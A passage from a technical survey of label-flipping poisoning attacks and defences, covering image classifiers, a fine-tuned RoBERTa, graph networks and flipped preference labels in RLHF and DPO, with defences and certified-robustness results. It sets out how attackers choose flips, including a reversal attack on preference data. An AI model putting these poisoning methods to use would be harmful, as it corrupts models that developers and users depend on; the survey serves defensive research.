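| 25%, random | 77.7% | 84.8% | 56% |
| 10%, steepest gradient | 86.6% | 86.9% | 97% |
| 25%, steepest gradient | 74.9% | 81.6% | 94% |

The network has 400 weights per training image, enough to memorise individual wrong labels. A memorised wrong label mostly affects inputs that closely resemble the mislabelled image, and most new images more closely resemble correctly labelled ones. Random flips reduced the network's accuracy by 6 points at a 10% flip rate and 16 points at 25%, whereas copying the label of the most similar training image would have reduced it by about 9 and 23 points.

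Training length matters for the same reason as for the SVMs on the Moon data. Horváth and colleagues found that the network memorised the wrong labels late in training, as the learning rate fell. Stopping at the best moment would have saved 7 points at a random flip rate of 25%, but only 1 point at 10%. They picked that moment using the test labels, so an operator without trusted labels would save less.

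Regularisation should also discourage memorising, since a penalty on large weights makes it harder to fit a label that contradicts similar examples. This network had such a penalty and still fitted more than half of the wrong labels. It fitted nearly all of the wrong labels on the steep-gradient images, probably because those images are unusual and few correctly labelled ones resemble them.

Choosing flips by gradient lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 points more than flipping at random. When a quarter of the images had their labels flipped, three other ways of choosing them left accuracy between 73.5% and 76.2%, compared with 77.7% for random flips. Unlike ALFA, none of these rules takes retraining into account, so a better attack on this network may well exist.

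### A fine-tuned text classifier

RoBERTa is a language model trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. Developers turn it into a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* reports results for RoBERTa fine-tuned to separate positive from negative film reviews, using three passes through 20,000 reviews from the film website IMDB.

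The flips are the same as in the earlier SVM test on these reviews, where the attacker chose the reviews with the steepest loss gradient. With two classes, this gradient is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. $1-p$ is 0.01 for a review that the model classifies correctly with 99% confidence and 0.5 for one where it gives both labels equal probability, so the attack mostly relabels reviews that are hard to classify. The last column shows the SVM results for comparison.

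| Labels flipped | RoBERTa, lowest error during training | RoBERTa, final error | SVM on RoBERTa's features, final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 9.6% |
| 25% | 11.7% | 13.9% | 11.1% |
| 30% | 13.3% | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| 35% | 17.3% | 19.5% | 13.4% |
| 40% | 22.1% | 22.8% | 14.2% |

Flipping 10% of the labels lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by less than one point, and flipping 40% lowered it by 14 points. Xiao and colleagues' optimised attacks had brought SVMs close to 50% error by flipping 20% of the labels, but those SVMs had only 500 training examples and the flips were much better chosen. The RoBERTa experiment didn't include a comparison with random flips, so it isn't clear that choosing flips by gradient did any extra harm. On CIFAR-10, a similar rule did only slightly more harm than random flips.

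The SVM's advantage at high flip rates is partly an artefact of its features, which came from a model trained on the correct labels. The same caveat applies to FLORAL, the defence that the paper tests on these features.

### Data selection that favours flipped labels

To save computing time, developers may train on part of their data or use some examples more often. A common approach favours examples with a high loss or a large gradient, because the model should have most to learn from them, but mislabelled examples also have high losses.

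Horváth and colleagues consider an attacker who changes the labels of up to half the examples before training, to exploit this kind of selection and lower test accuracy. The attacker knows the training data and can train a model on the correct labels. The operator has only the altered data, and scores the examples with a few small, briefly trained models called proxies. The attacker never sees these proxies.

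EL2N, a popular score, measures how far a proxy model's predicted probabilities are from the given label. The table compares a network trained on the quarter of CIFAR-10 with the highest EL2N scores against one trained on a random quarter.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy, random quarter | Accuracy, highest EL2N |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 83.6% |
| 10%, random | 81.8% | 27.5% |
| 10%, steepest gradient | 82.8% | 46.3% |
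| 25%, steepest gradient | 74.7% | 9.4% |

In the last row, 87% of the selected labels were wrong, and the network did no better than guessing. At a 10% flip rate, wrong labels can make up at most 40% of the selected quarter, which doesn't fully explain an accuracy of 27.5%. A random quarter of a dataset with 40% of its labels flipped still gave 65.3%. The correctly labelled images that EL2N selects are the hardest ones, and they apparently can't outweigh wrong labels as well as ordinary images can. (On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, EL2N was a bad choice even without flips, with 30.6% accuracy against 63.1% for a random quarter.)

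Whether a score will do this depends on how well it separates wrong labels from right ones. Let $A$ be the chance that a randomly drawn flipped example scores higher than a randomly drawn correct one. Horváth and colleagues prove that if the operator keeps the highest-scoring share $\alpha$ of the data and

$$A \ge 1-\alpha(1-\alpha),$$

the selected part has at least as high a rate of wrong labels as the whole dataset. The threshold is 0.81 when $\alpha$ is a quarter. With 25% steep-gradient flips, every loss-based score they measured was above 0.92.

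Importance sampling keeps all the data but visits some examples more often, making a smaller update at each visit to compensate. When the flipped labels were on the 25% of images with the largest gradients, sampling by gradient size sent 83% of visits to flipped images. All three training runs diverged, and accuracy fell to 10%.

However, extra visits to flipped images don't always do harm. With 10% random flips, the same sampler visited flipped images 5.9 times as often as uniform sampling would, yet the network trained with it reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for ordinary training. That network also fitted fewer than 5% of the wrong labels. This result doesn't fit well with Horváth and colleagues' suggestion that networks memorise a wrong label through repeated exposure.

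Horváth and colleagues' own selection rule ranks the examples by loss under three proxies and keeps those whose average rank is closest to the middle. With 25% steep-gradient flips, only 3.6% of the selected labels were wrong, and accuracy was 85.9%. Another rule selected almost no wrong labels but reached only 79.7% accuracy, because it kept mostly easy images. The middle-rank rule also beat the other selection rules against a first attempt to evade the proxies, which flipped the labels of the images whose margins varied most while another model trained. They didn't test an attacker who can see the proxies or who optimises flips against the way the operator trains them.

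### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) describes label flipping against these models as underexplored, since most research has studied attacks that change the links between nodes.

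Attackers face the same two-level problem as with SVMs. Some follow gradients, and others make the problem tractable by replacing the graph network with a simpler model. This model may be a linear version of the network or a neural tangent kernel, which treats a very wide network as a kernel machine. Because these attackers optimize the flips against the simpler model, the flips may do less harm to the real network.

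*Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a cruder attack that needs neither a model nor the nodes' features. The attacker picks important nodes, for example those with the most links, and gives each a random wrong label. The attack targets networks that add noise to users' data to protect their privacy, and the attacker flips the labels before the networks add the noise.

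*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* cites a critique of how such attacks have been evaluated, *Rethinking label poisoning for GNNs: Pitfalls and attacks*. Two problems from the SVM experiments are also likely to arise on graphs. First, small training sets make results depend on chance. If only 140 nodes have labels, a 10% budget is 14 flips, and a different choice of labelled nodes could change the outcome as much as the attack does. Second, poorly tuned settings can make a model look easier to attack than it is.

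### Flipped preferences

Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, so a label flip swaps the winner and the loser. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from these pairs to give each answer a score $r$. It estimates the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ as

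$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}.$$

The reward model is a two-class classifier on pairs of answers. Its margin is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score, and training minimises the logistic loss on this margin. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) scores an answer as $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, without a separate reward model. Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant. If $\beta$ is 1 and training has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's, the margin is $\ln 2 + \ln 2 \approx 1.39$ and the loss is 0.22. Flipping the label changes the margin to −1.39 and the loss to 1.61.

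In this example, the correct label pulls the model towards the better answer with a strength of 0.2, and the flipped label pulls it towards the worse one with a strength of 0.8. The two strengths always add up to 1, so if the model scores answers linearly from fixed features, each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector. The attack in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* relies on this. The vector is $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' features, so flips matter most on pairs of very different answers.

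Availability damage is harder to define for a chatbot than for a classifier, because a chatbot's answers have no single correct label. A reasonable equivalent is that answers to ordinary prompts become so much worse, as judged by people or a trusted grader, that the chatbot is no longer useful. An attack that only changes answers about one politician would do narrower damage. For a reward model, availability damage can still be measured by clean test error, which is the share of correctly labelled, unseen pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Random guessing gives an error of 50%.

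Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, measured how far flipped labels move a model from the one that correct labels would have produced. They used 160,000 pairs of Reddit answers and flipped the labels on 48,000 of them (30%), which they call a severe stress test. The model was a linear scoring layer on fixed text features, so it only ranked existing answers. For each of 5,000 prompts, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities, to compare the probabilities that the clean and attacked models gave to 100 candidate answers.

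They chose the flips in three ways: at random, by selecting the pairs with the largest effect on the gradient, or by trying to reverse what the model would have learned. In the reversal attack, the target is a set of parameters as far from the starting point as those learned from clean labels, but in the opposite direction. This closely resembles Zhao and colleagues' attack with inverted labels.

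| Training method | No flips | Random | Largest effect | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

With ordinary DPO, the reversal attack moved the model seven times as far as random flips did, by this measure. For a model that should choose evenly between two answers, a divergence of 0.041 corresponds to a split of 36 to 64, and one of 0.289 to a split of 17 to 83.

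Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger divergence doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. The penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point produced a divergence of 0.069 even with no flipped labels, which is more than random flips caused in ordinary DPO.

Trimming removes the 48,000 pairs whose flips would have the largest effect. The operator can find them in the altered data because the size of the effect doesn't depend on which answer is marked as preferred. Trimming works very well against flips on exactly those pairs, and the remaining 0.018 is due to the discarded data. It backfires against the reversal attack, because only 42% of the flipped pairs were among those removed. About a quarter of the remaining labels were therefore still wrong, and the model had lost many useful correct ones.

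The correction for random flips gave the best result against random flips. It gave the worst against the reversal attack, which violates its assumption that flips are random, and its model ended up nearly four times as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO's. Attacks hardly changed the results of WDPO, which was designed for data that change after training, but its model was 0.096 away from the clean model even without an attack.

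When few labels are flipped, training without the penalty can be the better choice. Yang and colleagues tested the reversal attack on 6,000 Reddit pairs, comparing the probabilities of just two answers per prompt. The attack moved ordinary DPO away from the clean model by 0.015 at a 5% flip rate, 0.035 at 10% and 0.110 at 30%. With the penalty, the figures were 0.030, 0.034 and 0.043, so at 5% the model ended up further from the clean one with the penalty than without it.

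## Defences that correct flipped labels or train against them

Most of the models in the last few sections were trained on the altered labels without correction. An operator can instead try to correct the labels before training, or change the training so that wrong labels do less harm. Researchers usually test these defences with flips chosen against an undefended model. An attacker who knew about the defence could choose different flips, so these tests can overstate how well a defence works.

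### Relabelling by neighbours

Strong attacks on linear classifiers often flip examples far from the boundary, where nearly all the surrounding examples belong to one class. A single false label stands out there. Paudice and colleagues use this to repair the training set. The operator sets a neighbour count $k$ and an agreement threshold $a$ between 0.5 and 1. For each training example, the algorithm:

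1. finds the $k$ other training examples closest to it;
2. finds their most common label and the share of them that carry it;
3. gives the example that label if the share is at least $a$, and otherwise leaves its label alone.

The operator then trains on the new labels as usual, or repeats the procedure until no label changes.

Take six similar spam messages, each of which has the other five as its nearest neighbours, and set $k = 5$ and $a = 0.8$. The result of one pass depends on how many of the six labels the attacker flipped:

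| Flips | Neighbours of a flipped message | Neighbours of an unflipped message | Wrong labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 right, 0 wrong | 4 right, 1 wrong | 0 |
| 2 | 4 right, 1 wrong | 3 right, 2 wrong | 0 |
| 3 | 3 right, 2 wrong | 2 right, 3 wrong | 3 |
| 4 | 2 right, 3 wrong | 1 right, 4 wrong | 6 |

The algorithm repairs one or two flips completely. With four flips it makes things worse, because the two messages that still have the right label have four mislabelled neighbours out of five, and the algorithm gives them the wrong label too. Near the boundary, neighbours come from both classes and seldom reach 80% agreement, so flips there usually go uncorrected, though they also tend to do less damage.

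Paudice and colleagues tested this defence against their own greedy attack with 20% of the labels flipped. Without the defence, the attack raised the error to between 2.8 and 6 times its original level. With it, the error was about the same as on clean data for the breast cancer and Spambase datasets, and slightly higher for the digits 1 and 7. When no labels had been flipped, the defence made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it relabelled some correct examples.

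They set the threshold $a$ to 0.5. With two classes, the most common label always has a share of at least 0.5, so at this setting the algorithm replaces each point's label with the majority label of the point's neighbours. The linear classifier then learns to imitate a nearest-neighbour classifier. Higher thresholds changed fewer labels and gave less protection. On the breast cancer data, a larger $k$ worked better when many labels were wrong, and a smaller $k$ was slightly better when few or none were.

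To choose $k$, the operator needs validation data with trustworthy labels. Paudice and colleagues consider a small trusted set realistic, but theirs had 100 examples, as many as the training set. An operator with 100 trusted examples could train on those and discard the suspect data.

Removing suspicious examples has also had mixed results. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) found that flipped labels did less harm than poisoned examples with freely chosen features, but were harder to detect. It also tested a defence called RLS, which helped somewhat on MNIST but did worse than no defence on Spambase.

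### Correcting the kernel matrix

In 2011 Biggio and colleagues proposed a defence for SVMs that doesn't look for the flipped labels. An SVM finds its training weights $\alpha_i$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,y_iy_j\,K_{ij} - \sum_i \alpha_i,$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of examples $i$ and $j$. Suppose that chance flips every label independently with probability $\mu$. The product $y_iy_j$ of two different labels then shrinks, on average, by a factor of

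$$(1-\mu)^2 + \mu^2 - 2\mu(1-\mu) = (1-2\mu)^2,$$

while the product of a label with itself is always 1. The correction therefore multiplies the similarity of every pair of different examples by $(1-2\mu)^2$ and leaves $K_{ii}$ unchanged. The factor is 0.64 for $\mu = 0.1$ and 0.25 for $\mu = 0.25$.

The correction increases the influence of the $K_{ii}$ terms, which grow with the square of $\alpha_i$. It therefore penalizes large weights more, so training spreads the weight over more examples and no single label matters much. This is a sensible response to random flips because their effects mostly cancel out.

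Xiao, Xiao and Eckert adapted ALFA to attack the corrected SVM. They found that the SVM resisted random flips but "still greatly suffers from ALFA", though they gave no figures. The correction assumes that flips are independent, but the attacker picks flips that push the boundary the same way. The correction also treats every pair of examples alike, whether or not their labels are false. Spreading the weight evenly across examples doesn't stop the effects of many flips from adding up. At $\mu = 0.5$, with balanced classes and an RBF kernel, every example has the same weight, and each flip reverses one example's contribution to the score.

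*Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* addresses a similar concern, that an SVM bases its decisions on only some of its training examples, but proposes a different countermeasure.

### Training against simulated flips

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. Developers mostly use it against altered inputs, and that training doesn't protect well against flipped labels. One test used ALFA-tilt, an attack related to ALFA that tilts the model's decision boundary. After it flipped 25% of the labels in the Moon data, a small network trained against altered inputs was 72.0% accurate, compared with 75.0% for the same network without that training.

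Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach report that result in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, which proposes adversarial training with label flips. Their method, FLORAL, treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The SVM commits to its weights $\alpha_i$, and a simulated attacker responds by flipping labels that carry a lot of weight. Each round has four steps:

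1. Take the $B$ training examples with the largest weights.
2. Pick $k$ of them at random and flip their labels for this round only.
3. Compute the gradient of the SVM's objective with those labels, and move the weights a small step against it.
4. Adjust the weights so that each lies between 0 and $C$ and the two classes have the same total.

If we ignore the offset $b$, step 3 changes the weight of example $i$ by $-\eta(m_i - 1)$, where $m_i$ is its margin and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose an example has a margin of 1.5, and a similar example of the same class, with a weight of 2 and a similarity of 0.8, contributes 1.6 to that margin. In an ordinary round, the first example's weight falls by $0.5\eta$. If the simulated attacker flips the similar example, its contribution becomes −1.6, so the first example's margin drops to −1.7 and its weight rises by $2.7\eta$. Over many rounds,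 this should shift weight from the most influential examples to their neighbours.

FLORAL can also undo real flips. A mislabelled example usually has a different label from its neighbours, so it tends to have a low margin and a large weight. The simulated attacker is then likely to pick it, and flipping its label again restores the right one. With $B = 2k$, as in the experiments, each example in the top group has a 50% chance of being flipped in each round. On the Moon data, FLORAL undid only 25% to 35% of the original flips.

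The table gives the final accuracy on Moon, averaged over five runs. All the SVMs have the same kernel settings.

| Attack | Labels flipped | Plain SVM | Relabelling | Kernel correction | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 96.8% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 96.6% |
| ALFA | 5% | 94.6% | 96.4% | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| ALFA | 10% | 89.3% | 95.4% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| ALFA | 25% | 75.0% | 74.0% | 72.9% | 76.3% |
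| ALFA-tilt | 5% | 93.9% | 89.6% | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| ALFA-tilt | 10% | 88.6% | 89.6% | 93.0% | 92.8% |
| ALFA-tilt | 25% | 72.2% | 79.1% | 72.3% | 82.4% |
| Greedy retraining | 5% | 96.7% | 88.0% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Greedy retraining | 10% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Greedy retraining | 25% | 82.2% | 90.6% | 85.3% | 90.3% |

FLORAL loses almost no accuracy on clean data, and at a 25% flip rate it recovers 10 points against ALFA-tilt and 8 against greedy retraining. Against ALFA itself, its gain over a plain SVM never exceeds 1.3 points. One likely reason is that examples with margins above 1 have no weight in a trained SVM, so the attacker that FLORAL simulates rarely flips them, while ALFA flips the examples with the largest margins first. At flip rates of 5% and 10%, relabelling resisted ALFA better than FLORAL did.

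Relabelling's 88.1% accuracy on clean labels looks like an artefact, because the same method reached 96.4% after ALFA had flipped 5% of the labels. It also reached 95.2% and 96.4% on clean labels with other kernel settings, which don't affect the relabelling step. Its failures at high flip rates are more believable, because when flips are clustered, a point's neighbours can have wrong labels too. When ALFA-tilt flipped 25% of the labels on the digits 1 and 7, relabelling cut the SVM's accuracy from 71.3% to 52.6%, while FLORAL raised it to 78.8%. On film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 85.8% for the plain SVM, 70.6% with relabelling and 86.4% with FLORAL.

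Bal and colleagues tried several values of $k$ and reported the best results, which makes FLORAL look better. Small values worked best on clean data and larger ones when many labels were wrong, so an operator would need a fair idea of the flip rate to choose $k$. They also matched the settings of relabelling and kernel correction to the true flip rate. They prove that, with small enough steps, the weights converge to an equilibrium of the game if they start close to it, but the theorem doesn't limit the error that an attacker can cause.

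### Trimming or capping the loss

An operator who expects wrong labels to fit badly might train a model, discard the examples with the highest loss and train again. But ALFA looks for false labels that the retrained model fits well. In the one-feature example from the theory section, flipping the ten far points moves the weight to $w = -0.1$. Each flipped point then has a hinge loss of 0, and each of the 90 correctly labelled near points has a loss of 1.1. Discarding the ten examples with the highest loss therefore removes ten correct labels. The remaining 80 near points pull $w$ up with a strength of 80, the flipped points still pull it down with a strength of 100, and the classifier still misclassifies every point.

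Capping the loss at 2 per example seems better because the best classifier is then the correct one, $w = 1$, which has a total loss of 20, compared with 99 for $w = -0.1$. But a capped loss isn't convex, so training may not find its minimum. If gradient descent starts at $w = 0$, where no example has reached the cap, it still moves to $-0.1$ and stops there. It reaches the correct classifier only if it starts above 0.1.

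Many robust methods also require the user to know or estimate how much of the data is bad. Paudice and colleagues point out that a robust form of logistic regression assumes the poisoning level is known, and that a trimming method for linear regression needs an estimate of the number of poisoned points.

For preference data, Yang and colleagues trim the pairs whose flips would have the largest effect. As described earlier, this can backfire if the attacker flips other pairs. Soft trimming, their milder version, keeps all the pairs but gives those with large effects less weight. With 48,000 pairs to trim, the pair with the largest effect gets a weight of 0.09 and the middle one 0.30. Against flips on the pairs with the largest effect, soft trimming left a divergence of 0.064 from the clean model, compared with 0.018 for full trimming and 0.155 for ordinary training. Against the reversal attack,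 adding soft trimming to the penalty on large changes reduced the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.123.

Their worst-case bound helps explain why trimming can backfire. When the operator removes 30% of the pairs, an attacker who flips the same number of the remaining pairs can shift the average gradient by up to 0.43 times the largest remaining effect. Without trimming, the limit is 0.3 times the average effect of the top 30%. Trimming therefore lowers the limit only if the removed pairs have, on average, at least 1.43 times the effect of the strongest remaining pair. Trimming also discards useful data. Across three preference datasets, trimming combined with the penalty beat ordinary training at flip rates of 20% to 30%, but at lower rates the combination could do more harm than good.

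### Cleaning by confidence and disagreement

An operator can estimate the flip rate without trusted labels. Horváth and colleagues briefly trained three small networks on CIFAR-10 and flagged each image if all three gave its label a probability below one half. When 25% of the labels had been flipped, on the images with the steepest gradients, this method flagged about 23% of the images. It caught 80% of the wrong labels, and 88% of the labels it flagged were wrong. The training has to be brief because networks trained for longer would have memorised many of the false labels.

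Training only on the examples whose labels fit best can improve accuracy only slightly. DivideMix, a method for learning from noisy labels, uses each example's loss to estimate how likely its label is to be correct. Horváth and colleagues used that estimate to select a quarter of the images. Ordinary training on all the images had reached 74.9% accuracy. Only 0.05% of the selected labels were wrong, but a network trained on them reached just 77.4%, because most of the selected images were easy. The full DivideMix method, which uses all the images and changes the training objective, reached 84.8%.

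The paper's own sampling method, DR-IS, got 84.5% in about a fifth of DivideMix's time. It ranks the images by loss under each of the three small networks and samples an image more often if its ranks differ. A mislabelled image might rank at 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 is hardest, which gives a variance of about 0.00007. A correctly labelled borderline image might rank at 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, with a variance of 0.042. A small constant ensures that every image is still sampled occasionally.

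With 25% random flips, DR-IS raised accuracy from 77.7% to 87.0%, but on clean labels it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Like the sampler described earlier, DR-IS compensates for rare visits with larger updates. Horváth and colleagues hypothesise that correct labels erase the effect of these visits before the network starts to memorise. Large updates can destabilise training. With some of the flips they tried, one run in three collapsed until they introduced the learning rate gradually.

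### Attacks adapted to the defence

An attacker can adapt to a defence by including it in the training step they are trying to spoil. In Paudice and colleagues' greedy attack, running the relabelling algorithm before each retraining would add little computation, since it compares only 100 examples with one another. The attacker could then find clusters of flips like the four that produced six wrong labels. Paudice and colleagues left for future work both colluding flips and attacks that try to avoid detection.

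Attacking FLORAL this way would take more computation, because every candidate set of flips requires hundreds of training rounds, with random choices in each. An adapted attack might still succeed.

For deep networks, *BadLabel* (2023) designs label flips to challenge methods for learning from noisy labels, and proposes a new method to handle them. Horváth and colleagues tried to evade DR-IS by flipping the labels of images with unstable margins. DR-IS still reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for ordinary training, but they didn't optimise the flips against DR-IS itself.

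| Defence | What the operator has to supply | Test with flips adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour relabelling | $k$, a threshold, and trusted data to set them | None |
| Kernel correction | A guess at the flip rate | Adapted ALFA, which did great damage |
| FLORAL | The number of simulated flips per round | None |
| Trimming preference pairs | An upper limit on the number of flips | None, but the bound covers any choice of flips within the limit |
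| DivideMix | No trusted labels | None in the CIFAR-10 comparison |
| DR-IS | Small networks that haven't memorised the labels | One attempt at evasion, not optimised against it |

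## Proven upper limits on the damage

A certificate applies to a single test input. It consists of a number $r$ and a proof that changing any $r$ or fewer training labels would not alter the classifier's prediction for that input.

The operator has to compute certificates from the labels they hold, and an attacker may already have flipped some of these. The guarantee still applies. If the attacker flipped 30 labels and an input's certificate is 40, the correct labels are only 30 changes away, so training on them would have given the same prediction. (That prediction may of course have been wrong all along.)

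Researchers combine many certificates into the certified accuracy at $r$ flips, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate of at least $r$. Suppose a classifier gets four of five inputs right, and those four have certificates of 0, 12, 60 and 200. Its certified accuracy is 80% at 0 flips, 60% at 10, 40% at 50 and 20% at 100. An attacker with 50 flips therefore can't push accuracy on these inputs below 40%.

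A classifier that ignores its training data and always gives the same answer has an unlimited certificate for every input. On a balanced two-class test set, it therefore achieves 50% certified accuracy at any number of flips.

### Voting over randomly flipped labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, built the first classifier with certificates of this kind against any poisoning attack. In principle, it trains on every possible pattern of flipped training labels and takes a majority vote of the resulting predictions. Each vote is weighted by how likely its pattern is when each label is flipped with probability $q$.

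The random flips partly hide the attacker's. If the attacker flips a label and chance flips it back, the model trains on the same label as if neither had happened. The random training sets made from the altered labels therefore overlap with those made from the original ones. For $r$ adversarial flips, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two collections is $r(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, which falls to zero as $q$ approaches one half. If the winning answer has a share $p$ of the vote, it stays the winner as long as

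$$r \le \frac{-\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

When $q = 0.4$, the formula certifies 19 flips if the winning answer has 99% of the vote, and 76 if it has 99.9999%. Certifying 1,000 flips would require the losing answer's share to be below about 1 in $10^{71}$, which is too small to establish by retraining on random samples.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid retraining by using a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its score for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the features. Random label flips make the score a sum of independent random terms, so the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, limits how often the score falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

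The features must not depend on the labels under attack, or flips could change them too. To separate the digits 1 and 7, Rosenfeld and colleagues took features from a network trained on the other eight digits. (They also used the training labels to set the penalty on large weights, although the proof treats that penalty as fixed.)

The table gives results for these two digits, with 13,007 training images. The second column gives the accuracy of an ordinary neural network, without smoothing, after a fairly crude attack that chose a separate set of flips for each test image.

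| Flips | Ordinary network, after attack | Smoothed, $q=0.3$, certified | Smoothed, $q=0.45$, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 94.0% | 78.6% |
| 100 (0.8%) | 91.6% | 89.2% | 75.4% |
| 500 (3.8%) | 46.7% | 74.7% | 70.0% |
| 1,000 (7.7%) | 15.0% | 57.3% | 65.6% |
| 2,000 (15.4%) | 0.7% | 40.9% | 59.5% |

Heavier noise lowers accuracy when the attacker can flip only a few labels, but it gives better certificates when the attacker can flip many. At 500 or more flips, the smoothed classifiers are provably harder to attack than the ordinary network, and the attack on that network could probably be improved.

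Certificates were weaker on harder data. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels. On 25,000 film reviews, the best certified accuracy was 53.9% at 100 flips and 48.0% at 200, the latter worse than always giving the same answer. A review classifier's actual accuracy after 200 flips could be much higher. In the earlier IMDB experiment, flipping 10% of the labels lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by less than one point, though RoBERTa is a different model and the flips were not especially well chosen.

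### Voting between models with separate labels

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get larger certificates from a simpler idea. They divide the training labels among $k$ models, so that each flip can affect only one of them, and let the models vote:

1. Sort the training images by their pixel values, ignoring the labels, and deal them out in turn to $k$ parts.
2. Learn features from all the images, again without labels.
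3. Train one model on the labels of each part.
4. For each test input, give the answer with the most votes.

Flipping a label can't move an image to another part, so $r$ flips can change at most $r$ votes. Each changed vote can narrow the winner's lead by two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up may gain it. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the certificate is therefore

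$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

ignoring ties. Suppose 250 models vote 160 to 60, with the other 30 votes spread over other classes. After 49 flips, the winner still leads by at least 111 to 109. The fiftieth flip can produce a tie at 110, which goes to the class with the lower number. The certificate is thus 50 if that class is the original winner and 49 if it isn't.

The last column of the table gives the number of flips at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

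| Data | Models | Labels per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| Traffic signs (43 classes) | 400 | 98 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

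No certificate can exceed half the number of models. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate with 50 or 250 models is at or just below that limit, so the number of models restricts it. Adding models raises the limit but leaves each model with fewer labels to learn from.

The best CIFAR-10 result is 392 flips, more than twice the 175 that smoothing achieved with features from the same method, SimCLR. The gap is larger on MNIST, at 645 flips against fewer than 200. Part of the MNIST gap comes from the features, because Rosenfeld and colleagues used only 30 simple components of the pixels, and their classifier was less than 60% accurate even without an attack.

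These certificates depend heavily on the attacker being unable to change the images. When Levine and Feizi also let the attacker add and remove training images, the models could no longer share features learned from the whole dataset, and the best median certificate on CIFAR-10 fell to 9.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a reason to think that voting can't be improved on by much. The conjecture is that if a learner needs $n$ clean examples to get an input right, the number of poisoned examples that a training set of $N$ can tolerate is proportional to $N/n$. If this is true, voting among models that learn as efficiently as possible is within a constant factor of the best achievable robustness, though that factor can still be large in practice.

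Levine and Feizi's proof also makes the very pessimistic assumption that one flipped label gives the attacker complete control of a model's vote. This may be about right for a model trained on 20 labels, but it is far too cautious for one trained on 5,000. Even so, the proof can never certify ten such models against more than 5 flips. A stronger guarantee requires knowing how many flips each model can withstand.

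### Exact certificates for very wide networks

Proving an upper limit on the damage is hard for an ordinary neural network because a flipped label affects every later training step. Very wide networks are easier to analyse. They have so many weights that training hardly changes any one of them, so their output changes almost linearly with the weights. In the limit of infinite width, the network becomes a kernel machine.

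The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes a network's output for another, averaged over random starting weights. It doesn't depend on the labels, so an attacker who flips labels can't change it. Training an infinitely wide network with the hinge loss gives an SVM with this kernel, and training it with a squared loss gives kernel regression.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* used this to produce LabelCert, the first exact certificate for neural networks against a poisoning attack. An exact certificate gives the true number of flips a prediction can withstand, rather than a safe underestimate. LabelCert first replaces the SVM's training step with the equations and inequalities that the trained weights must satisfy. Some of these contain products of labels and weights, but linear constraints can express these products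 exactly because each label is either +1 or −1. A solver then finds the permitted flips that push the test input's score furthest towards the other class. If the score's sign still doesn't change, the prediction is certified.

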